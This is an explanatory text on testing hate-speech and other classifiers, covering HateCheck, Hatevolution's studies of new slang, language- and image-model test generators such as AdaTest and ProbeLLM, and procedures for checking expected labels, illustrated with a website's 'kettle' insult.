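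The first version had 3,901 cases, averaging nine words each. Of these, 3,495 came from templates with slots for slurs and for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each case independently. Their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. At least four of the five confirmed the expected label for all but 22 cases. Röttger and colleagues removed these 22 and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total, so that no group would have fewer cases than the others. They also asked members of groups that have reclaimed slurs whether the examples using those slurs were realistic. The final suite has 3,728 cases.

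They tested four classifiers. Two were BERT models, one trained on 24,783 tweets from the collection that Sap and colleagues had examined for dialect bias, and the other on 99,996 tweets from a different collection. These models had macro F1 scores (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100 on their held-out sets. The other two classifiers were commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, tested in December 2020 and January 2021. The table shows accuracy in per cent, so the failure rate is 100 minus the accuracy.

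| Functional test | Expected label | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate with swear words | hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless swearing | non-hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
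| Negated hate | non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mention of a group | non-hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Extra spaces between letters | hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| All 2,563 hateful cases | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All 1,165 non-hateful cases | non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

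Negated hate means sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The two BERT models got only 17 and 16 of the 133 cases right, and Perspective did even worse, though it was the best of the four overall. SiftNinja scored 96.2% because it labelled almost everything non-hateful, which is also why it missed 92% of the plainest hateful statements. In the two rows on swearing, both BERT models and Perspective did well on the hateful and the harmless cases, which shows that they could distinguish between them.

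Average accuracy on a functional test can still hide which words a model gets wrong. The two BERT models had similar accuracy on reclaimed slurs, but they failed on different words. The model trained on the smaller collection misclassified all 47 cases that used one of three slurs for gay people, but got 32 of the other 34 right. It was right in 17 of the 19 cases with a slur reclaimed by Black people, while the model trained on the larger collection got all 19 wrong.

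The template cases also let us compare target groups, because they repeat the same 421 sentences with a different group filled in each time. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about every other group. The one trained on the larger collection did worst on disabled people, at 37.1%, followed by women at 52.3%. Perspective's accuracy stayed between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups, and SiftNinja's between 23.0% and 27.6%.

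Both BERT models have the same design, so their different weaknesses probably come from the training data. In the smaller collection, annotators had chosen between "hateful", "offensive" and "neither", and Röttger and colleagues merged the last two into "non-hateful". If the annotators tended to mark abuse of women as offensive rather than hateful, the model would have learned to label such abuse non-hateful. HateCheck alone can't confirm this, because it only shows the labels a classifier gives.

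Similar weaknesses turned up in other languages. For *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers write 36,582 cases in ten languages, then tested a model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data. Its macro F1 on held-out data in those three languages ranged from 73.3 to 84.7, but its accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. The labels have weaker support than those in the English suite because annotators disagreed more often and the researchers kept every case. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to annotators who had not followed the guidelines.

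Newer models don't automatically do well either. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran 20 models on HateCheck, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.74. However, they asked the models whether each text was "respectful" or "toxic". "I will hurt you" is toxic, but it is labelled "non-hateful" in HateCheck because it doesn't target a protected group. This mismatch between the question and the expected labels may explain part of GPT-4o's low score.

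### What a passed test shows

A high failure rate is good evidence of a weakness, but a low one shows only that these cases did not reveal any. Gardner and colleagues call this "negative predictive power", and it applies to every finite set of examples. A filter that passes the kettle suite may still miss "kettles, the lot of them" or a misspelling that the testers did not think of. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using HateCheck to supplement a held-out set of real posts.

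HateCheck also hasn't changed since its creators wrote it between 23 November and 13 December 2020, so it contains no insults or new meanings of old words that appeared later. The website's filter could pass all 29 tests and still let through every post that calls someone a kettle.

### Hatevolution

Hatevolution tests for ageing directly, in two experiments. The first uses 341 pairs of sentences from Reddit that differ in one expression. One sentence has an ordinary expression and the other a new one. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not, and the question is how often a model changes its answer within a pair:

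flip rate = (number of pairs with two different answers) / (number of pairs)

The pairs come from *NEO-BENCH*, for which Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English expressions that became popular around 2020 to 2023. Some name new things ("long covid"), some combine existing words ("doomscrolling"), and some are old words with a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol cars that block electric-car charging spots. Only 217 are of this last kind, like "kettle". They are hard to collect because searching for words missing from older texts doesn't find them. Zheng and colleagues found many of them by looking for jumps in Google searches for a word. For Chinese, *CNeo-Bench* (2026) takes new expressions from public sites such as Moegirlpedia, a wiki.

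Six of the 20 models had flip rates above 10%, and the highest was 16.0%. GPT-4o's rate was 9.4% and Perspective's was 2.9%. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to new words.

The newness of the words may not have caused the flips. Di Bonaventura and colleagues treat the two sentences of a pair as having the same meaning, but Zheng and colleagues state that their replacements are "not exact synonyms". In one passage, they replace "doomscrolling" with "anti-productivity". Some flips may therefore be justified by a change in meaning.

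The experiment also has no control in which one ordinary word replaces another. In the CheckList tests, such swaps changed the answer in 9% to 16% of cases. Those models did a different task, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that flip rates of this size can occur without any new words. The toaster case in the kettle suite is meant as such a control.

If newness caused the flips, we would also expect more of them for expressions that appeared after a model's training data ends. GPT-3.5's training data, for example, ends in September 2021, but its flip rate was 12.4% for expressions from 2020, 21.8% for those from 2021 and 12.4% for those from 2022.

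Finally, the flip rate doesn't depend on which answer was right, so a model that always gives the same answer, as OpenAI's Moderation API did, gets a perfect zero. The API's F1 score implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 pairs, were hateful. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether new words lead models to miss hate, which is the question that matters for the website.

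The second experiment uses 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The table shows F1 scores on the hateful label for four of the models. The second column is calculated from the published scores.

| Year | Hateful posts | GPT-4o | FLAN-T5-xl | Perspective | RoBERTa-dyna-r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
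| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Most models got worse at the hateful label over the years. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations and fail to recognise newer ones. Their example is "gammon", which first meant ham and later became a political insult. But GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, and none of these posts are newer than that. Old associations could still outweigh recent ones in such data, but most of the fall has a simpler explanation.

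F1 for a label tends to drop when the label becomes rarer, and hateful posts became rarer. The model FLAN-T5-small never predicted "hateful", so its F1 for the non-hateful label is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of non-hateful posts. This score rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, which means the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.

GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017, one for each label, imply that it caught about 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 30% of the others. Suppose it had done exactly as well in 2022. Among 100 posts, it would have caught 23.5 of the 29.4 hateful ones, missed 5.9 and wrongly flagged 21.2. Its F1 would have been

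2 × 23.5 / (2 × 23.5 + 5.9 + 21.2) = 0.63

The actual figure was 0.60, so the changing mix of posts accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 drop in GPT-4o's score. Judging by the 2022 scores, the model still caught about 80% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 36% of the others, so the rest of the drop came from additional false alarms. For this model, at least, there is no sign in this experiment that newer hate was harder to recognise.

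The posts come from a Singaporean collection by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. Local slang may have lowered the scores in every year, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is out of date.

The broadest claim in Hatevolution is that results on fixed test sets such as HateCheck don't carry over to tests that take time into account. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four fixed test sets and on their own two experiments, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The eight correlations range from −0.31 to 0.19, and all of their 90% confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) include zero. With only 20 models, these results can't establish a negative relationship or rule out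 a modest positive one.

The coefficients also don't match the scores published with them. Ranking the models by HateCheck score and by average yearly F1 gives a correlation of about +0.70, but the paper reports −0.27. Three of the four weakest models on HateCheck are also among the four weakest on the yearly posts. The published coefficient is probably a mistake, and models that did well on HateCheck mostly did well on the yearly posts too.

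One exception is a series of RoBERTa models trained on successive rounds of examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. Their macro F1 on HateCheck rose from 0.62 in the first round to 0.95 in the fourth, the best result of all 20 models, but stayed at about 0.6 on the real posts from 2017 to 2022.

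## Generating tests with language and image models

The website's testers can write a few dozen posts about kettles in an afternoon. But the audit found six other suspected gaps, and a small team soon runs out of new ways to phrase things. Templates don't help much, because they produce such similar posts. A test generator, usually a language model for text or an image model for pictures, can produce hundreds of varied cases in minutes.

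Testers can use a language or image model in three main ways. They can describe a behaviour in writing and ask the model for cases that show it. They can also search for errors by generating many inputs, running the classifier on them and keeping the ones it gets wrong. With images, they can change attributes such as the weather or the colour of a car while keeping the correct label the same.

### Filling a written specification

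In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of HateCheck's 29 behaviours, leaving out those that concern unusual spellings. They asked for 40 messages for each combination of behaviour and target group. If a plain description of the behaviour gave poor results, they reworded it, then added an example from HateCheck. For behaviours that involve slurs, they also listed the slurs.

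A second, smaller language model then checked the messages. For negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", the model first had to confirm that the message contained a negation. A program deleted the negation, and the model had to find hate in what was left. Of 5,874 messages, 4,731 passed.

Jin and colleagues ran HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, on both the new cases and the originals:

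| Behaviours | Less accurate on generated cases | Less accurate on HateCheck | Difference under 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hateful | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 non-hateful | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| All 24 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

HateBERT was therefore weaker than HateCheck had shown on 13 behaviours and stronger on 8, so neither test suite can replace the other. Both differences may have arisen because HateBERT gave generated text lower hate scores whatever the label. Its average score for hateful cases was 0.91 on HateCheck and 0.77 on the generated ones, and for non-hateful cases it was 0.63 and 0.36. GPT-3.5 often expressed hate without slurs or swear words, for instance by asking why women bother with education and careers, and HateBERT missed many such messages. The harmless generated cases were probably easier because they also contained fewer offensive words that could set off a false alarm.

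The generated messages were more varied than HateCheck's and easier for GPT-2 to predict. Jin and colleagues take this predictability as a sign that the messages are more natural. But it is weak evidence that they resemble what people post, because text from one language model tends to be easy for another to predict.

A language model can also extend existing tests. *TestAug* (Yang, Haque et al., 2022) gave GPT-3 the description of a CheckList test and three examples, such as "No one appreciates that airline." GPT-3 generated sentences like "No one appreciates that air traffic controller." Because "appreciates" appears in both sentences, a program could turn it into a slot for other verbs. A classifier trained on hand-checked outputs removed invalid sentences.

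For sentiment, the method generated 3,275 new sentences from 292 originals, and across three tasks it multiplied the number of sentences by 11 to 50. Yang and colleagues conclude that it saves at least 98% of the manual effort. They divided the number of new templates by the number of all templates (1,441 out of 1,470 for sentiment), so the figure measures output rather than hours. It excludes the time they spent labelling sentences to train the validity classifier.

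The TestAug paper compares how well its own suite and CheckList's reveal weaknesses by retraining a model on cases from one suite and counting its remaining errors on a mixed pool from both. BERT's error rate on sentiment fell from 33.9% to 9.0% with CheckList cases and to 8.3% with TestAug cases. On recognising paraphrased questions, it fell from 36.0% to 6.2% with CheckList cases and to 0.5% with TestAug cases. TestAug cases led to the lower average error rate for all ten models, though not for every ability. Part of this advantage comes from the comparison method, because the pool contained generated cases similar to those used to retrain the TestAug models.

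### Searching for inputs the classifier gets wrong

A specification only covers behaviours that somebody thought of. AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, uses the classifier's own answers to decide where to look next. Each test has a failure score, for example the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The testing loop works as follows:

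1. The tester opens a topic that contains a few tests. The classifier may pass all of them.
2. The program puts seven tests from the topic into a prompt. It favours tests with high failure scores and places them towards the end, where they influence the output most, but it also selects for variety and partly at random.
3. A language model (GPT-3 in the original) continues the list, typically 25 to 150 times, and each continuation is a proposed test.
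4. The target classifier labels every proposal, and the program sorts the proposals by failure score.
5. The tester reads only the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and can group them into subtopics.
6. The accepted tests join the topic, and the loop starts again from step 2.

The language model doesn't have to be very accurate, because a person checks every test that enters the topic. The tester can also start with a test that the classifier passes. In one session, a tester began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier correctly recognised as negative. As the tester accepted suggested variations, the classifier's confidence that the sentence was positive rose from 0 to 0.28, then 0.6, then 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good."

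Suppose the website uses this loop to check another suspicion from its audit, that the filter flags harmless posts which quote an insult. The filter flags a post when its abuse score is 0.50 or higher. The testers start with seven harmless posts, such as "My boss called me an idiot", and the filter lets all seven through with scores of 0.31 or less. The expected label for this topic is "harmless", so the abuse score serves as the failure score. These are the top three proposals from each of two rounds:

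| Round | Proposal | Abuse score | Tester's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You're an idiot if you believe the council. | 0.96 | Reject, because the post is abusive |
| 1 | Someone shouted "idiot" at my son on the bus. | 0.58 | Accept |
| 1 | Stop calling the nurses idiots. | 0.47 | Accept |
| 2 | Those nurses really are idiots. | 0.93 | Reject, because the post is abusive |
| 2 | Two men shouted "stupid idiot" at my son on the bus. | 0.88 | Accept |
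| 2 | Who wrote "idiots" on the nurses' door? | 0.74 | Accept |

The post about the nurses in round 1 is nearly a failure, so it is worth keeping for the next prompt. After two rounds, the testers have three failures in a topic that started with none. They also have a hypothesis that the filter adds up insulting words regardless of who is speaking, because the score rose when a second one appeared. The rejected posts ranked highest because the program assumes that everything in the topic is harmless. This kind of search collects invalid tests as readily as real failures, so someone has to separate them.

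### How much AdaTest helped testers

Ribeiro and Lundberg first tested AdaTest with ten people with a background in machine learning and language technology. The participants looked for failures in Microsoft's sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, used as an autocomplete system. Each completed eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList, in random order and with similar interfaces. Every task began with four tests that the model passed. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. In only one case, a participant found fewer failures with AdaTest, by a single test.

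The same sentiment classifier had failed 4% and 0% of CheckList's own tests on two of these topics, yet the participants found many failures. For example, the classifier was right about "I really liked this place" but called "I really like this place" neutral. The two results are compatible, because at a true failure rate of 4%, a search through 1,000 sentences would collect about 40 failures. A long list of failures from AdaTest therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it causes errors.

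The second study had 24 participants from the United States with no background in programming or data science, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political comments that Google's Perspective tool would rate as toxic. For each of two topics, they worked for five minutes with an interface that showed Perspective's score as they typed, then for ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

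Participants in this study always used AdaTest second, so they could apply what they had learned in the first five minutes. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that such learning accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive. The participants also wrote tests on behalf of the other political side, and reviewers from that side accepted these half as often as tests by its own members. For the website, this is a good reason to have older users review the tests about kettles.

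AdaTest also found failures that professionals had missed. One team had already used CheckList and GPT-3 on a classifier that picks out tasks in emails. In an hour with AdaTest, two of its members found new problems, such as tasks that follow a clause beginning with "while", and some that they thought they had fixed. (AdaTest has a repair loop as well, which retrains the classifier on the failures.)

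These results are from 2022, and the language model was GPT-3. Current models write better and follow instructions more closely, so the numbers are a poor guide to how large the gain would be today. Newer models would also improve the comparison tools.

### Steering the search, or automating it

AdaTest proposes tests that resemble the ones already in the topic. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, point out that this makes it hard to steer towards a new idea, and that the suggestions may lack diversity. Their extension, AdaTest++, lets testers type requests such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also offers fill-in prompts based on the habits of six experienced researchers. One of these researchers saw a sentiment classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and then asked whether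 it would make the same mistake on any sentence with a happy first half. Testers can check this kind of hypothesis directly with a typed request.

Six industry practitioners tried AdaTest++ for half an hour each and found 0.83 failures per minute. Three of them tested a sentiment classifier, and about 80% of the failures they found came from the language model rather than their own writing. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AdaTest++ beats AdaTest.

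Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, automated more of the search. They took the first five words of existing texts and had Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, continue them until they had 100,000 sentences. Nobody had labelled these, so the researchers looked for disagreement instead. Llama 2 and the target classifier both judged every sentence, and a program ranked the sentences by

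| p_classifier(label) − p_Llama(label) |

that is, by how far apart the two probabilities for the same label were. People read through the 10,000 sentences with the largest gaps, looked for phrases that kept coming up, and wrote templates to confirm each suspected weakness. They found 12 patterns for sentiment and 8 for toxicity.

One of the sentiment classifiers, a RoBERTa model trained on 15 datasets, had an accuracy of 92.4% on a standard benchmark but only 10.17% on sentences of the form "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." With "nice" in place of "awful", its accuracy was 57.29%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data contained more disappointments than pleasant surprises because film critics describe them more often. Another RoBERTa model, trained to detect toxicity, correctly classified only 8.99% of harmless complaints such as "This book is awful."

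The templates are essential because disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. Llama 2 itself was only 83.0% accurate on the toxicity benchmark.

### Varying the attributes of an image

Metzen and colleagues show that generated tests can miss serious classifier errors if they change only one attribute at a time. For minivans, such tests might include a red one, one in the snow and one seen from behind. The classifier ViT-B/16 answered "snowplow" for 300 of 1,000 images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. When they changed only one attribute of an ordinary minivan, the classifier kept giving the right answer.

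Combinations of attributes quickly become too numerous to test. Metzen and colleagues listed values for five attributes (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background), which gave 18,720 combinations. They used a method from software testing to choose a smaller set in which, for any three attributes, every combination of their values appears at least once. For example, at least one combination in the set includes "orange", "from behind" and "snowy". The set contained only 1,230 combinations, about 7% of the total, but it may miss a failure that depends on all five attributes.

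Each combination is turned into a written description, and an image model, Stable Diffusion, generates 16 pictures from it. The classifier labels all 19,680 pictures. A program then ranks the combinations by the median probability that the classifier assigns to a wrong category such as "snowplow". Using the median prevents a few badly drawn pictures from determining the ranking.

When Metzen and colleagues asked for "An image of a car", some combinations of colour, background and car type appeared less than once in 10,000 pictures. When the description named all three attributes, every combination appeared reasonably often.

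A classifier called VGG16 labelled 25% of the generated pictures of minivans in a snowy forest as snowplows, but a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1% of the same pictures. This suggests that most of the pictures show a recognisable minivan and that the errors are mainly the classifiers' fault. The researchers also picked 16 real photographs that matched the description. The classifiers mistook between 6 and 8 of these for snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B mistook 6. The generated pictures may therefore have made ConvNeXt-B's problem look smaller than it is, although 16 hand-picked photographs are limited evidence.

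An earlier method, *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021), needs no written descriptions. It trains an image model to compress each picture into 10 or 15 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. Small changes to these numbers produce slightly different pictures. Defuse keeps the ones that the classifier gets wrong and groups those with similar numbers, so that a person can label a whole group at once. It revealed that a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% test accuracy mistook certain 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs. The groups have no names, though, so someone has to work out what the pictures in each have in common.

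### From single failures to named patterns

Several methods from 2026 try to automate this last step and describe in words what a group of failures has in common. ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *PROBELLM*, also decides automatically how to divide its effort between breadth and depth. It arranges its test questions in a tree. One branch looks for new topics, and the other tries small variations on questions it already has. To choose which question v to build on next, it calculates

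score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where N(v) is the number of new questions it has already derived from v, E(v) is how many of those the model got wrong, N(u) is the corresponding count for the question one level up, and β sets the weight of exploration. Suppose β is 1 and N(u) is 22. A question with 10 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89. One with no failures in 2 attempts scores 0 + 1.24 = 1.24, so ProbeLLM tries that one next. If it keeps finding nothing there, the second term shrinks and the search returns to the more productive question.

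ProbeLLM can search the web and run code to verify the correct answers. It then groups similar failures. A language model reads typical and borderline failures from each group, along with similar questions that the tested model got right, and then names the group. The questions it got right help show where the weakness ends. ProbeLLM found 10 to 19 groups for each of four models, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks, but 32% to 51% of the failures didn't fit into any group. Each test case that led to a failure cost less than $0.10.

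Huang and colleagues tested ProbeLLM on 12 general-purpose language models, using questions with checkable answers, but did not test it on classifiers with fixed categories. The method should in principle work for classifiers too, but whether a post breaks a website's rules is harder to check than a fact or a program's output.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested their method on classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and suggests possible shortcuts, written as short pieces of code that check for a pattern, such as "the text contains 'never'". A program checks whether each pattern is associated with a particular label, then repeats the check on separate data. For patterns that pass, a language model edits the text as little as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the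 classifier was relying on the pattern.

In classifying whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on 9 of 10 shortcuts and RoBERTa on only 6, although both learned from the same data. A shortcut in the training data is therefore a reason to test a classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier has learned it.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) sorts failures by the words that trigger them. Some patterns were easy to identify in 2,320 verified failures of specialised text models. News classifiers often relied on the names of organisations. A classifier of software reports misclassified them when the word "bug" was removed, even if the rest of the report clearly described an error.

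### Choosing a method

Search is better when the testers don't know what is wrong, and a specification is better when they want to measure how bad a particular problem is. The two work well in sequence. After the search had suggested that quoted insults cause false alarms, the testers could describe this behaviour in a sentence, have a generator write new cases from the description, and accept or reject them without seeing the filter's answers. The failure rate on these cases would indicate how serious the problem is, whereas the failure rate among search results mostly reflects how extensively the program searched for failures. New cases also allow a fairer comparison between the old filter and a repaired one.

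A person needs to select the cases mainly when the correct answer is hard to check. Automatic selection makes sense for traffic signs or arithmetic. For abuse, it relies on a judge, usually another language model, that may lack information about the website's rules or its users' slang. AdaTest compromises by having a program rank the proposals and a person read the first few, which takes some time but keeps these decisions with people who know the site.

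The website has seven suspicions to test and limited time, so it would do well to run a couple of rounds on each before spending a whole day on quoted insults. A day on one topic could produce hundreds of failures with the same cause.

### What the generator itself doesn't know

A test generator's training data also ends at a cutoff date. If "kettle" became an insult after that date, a request for "insulting posts with new slang" will not produce that usage. Even with AdaTest's seven examples in the prompt, the generator may treat "My neighbour is a kettle" as a joke about appliances and continue with "My dentist is a toaster". This post passes the filter, and because the topic's expected label is "abusive", the program reports a failure when the classifier correctly labels the post as not abusive.

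GPT-HateCheck contains a real example of such a blind spot. One behaviour calls for harmless words that look or sound like slurs. For trans people, GPT-3.5 wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" Asked for a reclaimed slur, it wrote "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. Jin and colleagues think it did poorly on both behaviours because they depend on a second sense of a word. Listing the slurs in the prompt was not enough. Restrictions on offensive output may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues left hate speech out of TestAug because GPT-3 would not write profanity, and Jin and colleagues found Llama 2 even more likely to refuse than GPT-3.5.

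Automatic selection can fail for the same reason. SynthEval would rank a post that calls someone a kettle highly only if the reference model recognised the insult. If the filter assigns the post a 97% probability of being harmless and the reference model assigns 96%, the gap is 0.01 and the post ranks too low for anyone to read it. UNMASK looks for patterns in the training data, so it can't suggest a usage that is missing from that data. ProbeLLM's web search could find recent slang, but Huang and colleagues did not test it for this.

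Image models also have gaps. Metzen and colleagues warn that if an image model can't draw people from some marginalised group, their method will not reveal a classifier's errors on that group. When they planted errors in a classifier to test the method, it worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two later versions, apparently because version 1.5 followed the descriptions more closely.

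To measure how much language models know about new words, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean expressions and dated each one. They tested 21 models on expressions from before and after each model's cutoff, or its release date if no cutoff was published. The table shows the average share of correct answers for 13 commercial models and 8 models that anyone can download.

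| Task | Commercial, before cutoff | Commercial, after cutoff | Downloadable, before cutoff | Downloadable, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word, seen alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it after one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose it from four options to fill a gap | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

With one example sentence, the commercial models nearly tripled their score on defining words from after their cutoff, but they still failed on about two thirds of the words, with partly correct definitions counted as wrong. They were much better at picking the right word from four options. Writing tests is probably closer to defining a word, because the generator has to invent new situations in which the word fits.

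Models often don't know words that appeared shortly before their training cutoff. Kim and colleagues looked more closely at five models and found that the models could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their cutoff year, presumably because little text about those words existed when training ended. So the website shouldn't assume that a generator knows an insult from 2025 just because its training data runs into 2026.

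KoAGE covers only newly formed words. Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings, like "kettle", because such changes are hard to date. Such words may be harder for a generator, since the familiar meaning interferes with the new one. *CNeo-Bench* includes both kinds in Chinese, and the best of the 18 models tested defined 67.74% of the expressions correctly.

The website can supply what the generator lacks by putting dated source material in the prompt:

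> Since 2025, some commenters have used "kettle" as an insult for older people who lose their temper easily. Examples from our site include "Ignore him, he's a kettle" (March 2026) and "Typical kettle, boiling over about the bins" (May 2026). The word also keeps its ordinary meaning, as in "My kettle broke after a week" (May 2026). Our rules forbid insults. Write 20 varied posts that use the insult and contain no other abusive words.

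With the definition in the prompt, the generator doesn't have to infer the meaning, and the dates indicate that its training data may be out of date. The ordinary example makes it easier to ask for contrast pairs later. Some real posts are worth keeping out of the prompt, because a generator given only two examples may produce 20 variations on boiling over, and the held-out posts would show what it missed.

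The evidence that this works is indirect. KoAGE shows that even a single example greatly helps models define new words, and this prompt contains a definition and two examples of the insult. But KoAGE didn't measure whether models could write good tests with new words, and GPT-3.5's trouble with reclaimed slurs suggests that this can be harder. The website could check in an hour or two by requesting 40 posts with the source material and 40 with only the word "kettle" and the instruction, shuffling them, and asking moderators who know the insult to mark the posts that use it correctly. If, for example, 34 posts from the first set and 9 from the second are usable, the source material helps. If both numbers are low, the testers are better off writing these posts themselves.

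## Checking the expected labels and counting the failures

The website now has several hundred generated posts, each with an expected label. When the filter's output differs from that label, the filter or the test may be wrong. A test can be wrong when, for example, the generator has no information about the insult and produces "My dentist is a toaster". The testers therefore need to check the posts before counting failures.

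### How often the test is wrong

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, studied four methods that make test cases by changing words in existing sentences. The methods keep the original label, on the assumption that the change preserves the meaning. Classifiers based on BERT failed 3,262 of the 8,000 cases these methods produced. The researchers drew 500 of these failures and showed each to three native English speakers with a university degree.

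In 44% of the failures, most of these people chose a different label from the expected one, so the failure was a false alarm. For example, one method changed "frustrating patchwork" in a film review to "sparkling patchwork" but kept the label "negative". The altered sentence no longer meant the same as the original in 71% of the failures, and it read unnaturally in 57%. Only 15% had neither problem. The paper reports 1,435 real errors, but that is 44% of the 3,262 failures and so the number of false alarms. There would be about 1,830 real errors.

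The 44% is a share of the failures, and the share of bad labels among all 8,000 cases may be much lower. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test cases have the wrong label and that the classifier judges 95% of all cases correctly. It misjudges about 48 of the 950 correctly labelled cases. It also judges about 48 of the 50 mislabelled cases correctly, and the program counts each of these as a failure. About half of the failures are then false alarms, although only 5% of the labels are wrong. With a better classifier, the proportion of false alarms would be higher.

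Current language models write more sensible text than these word-swapping methods, so the website may get fewer bad cases. Generated images still need checking. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted only 11 of 25 generated pictures of handwritten digits. Adjusting the generator to stay closer to typical images raised the share accepted to at most 80%.

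Tests made from real texts can have wrong labels too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a fault in DetectRL, a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text. In one of its test sets, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human were machine-written, because of an error when its creators split the data. A perfect detector would have appeared to misclassify a third of the texts labelled as human.

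### A procedure for checking

Four problems come up repeatedly. Here they are for posts with the expected label "abusive":

| Problem | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | My kettle boiled over again. | Remove it |
| Ambiguous | What a kettle! | Add context or remove it |
| Unnatural | He is a kettle-type elderly anger man. | Remove it |
| Near-duplicate | "Typical kettle, moaning about the bins" and "Typical kettle, moaning about the buses" | Keep one |

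Real posts contain bad grammar and spelling mistakes, so reviewers should judge whether one of the site's users could have written the post, and ignore whether it is good English. They should answer this separately from the question about the label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also separates these questions for images, since people may recognise the object in a cartoon-like picture even if the classifier would never be given such a picture in use. It also reports how often people answered "unsure", as a measure of ambiguity.

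The website could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone runs the filter, the testers write down the rules for removing a post.
2. Software groups posts that share most of their words, and a tester keeps one from each group.
3. The testers mix the insulting posts with about as many harmless ones that contain "kettle", shuffle them, and hide the expected labels and the source of each post.
4. Three people label every post on their own as "abusive", "harmless" or "can't tell", and say whether a user could have written it.
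5. A post stays if at least two of the three chose the expected label and at least two found it believable. (HateCheck's creators asked for four out of five on the label.)
6. The testers apply these rules to every post, whether or not the filter gets it right.

At ten seconds per post, three people need a combined two hours to check 240 insulting posts, and including the harmless posts doubles that time. Huang and colleagues paid their reviewers £300 in total.

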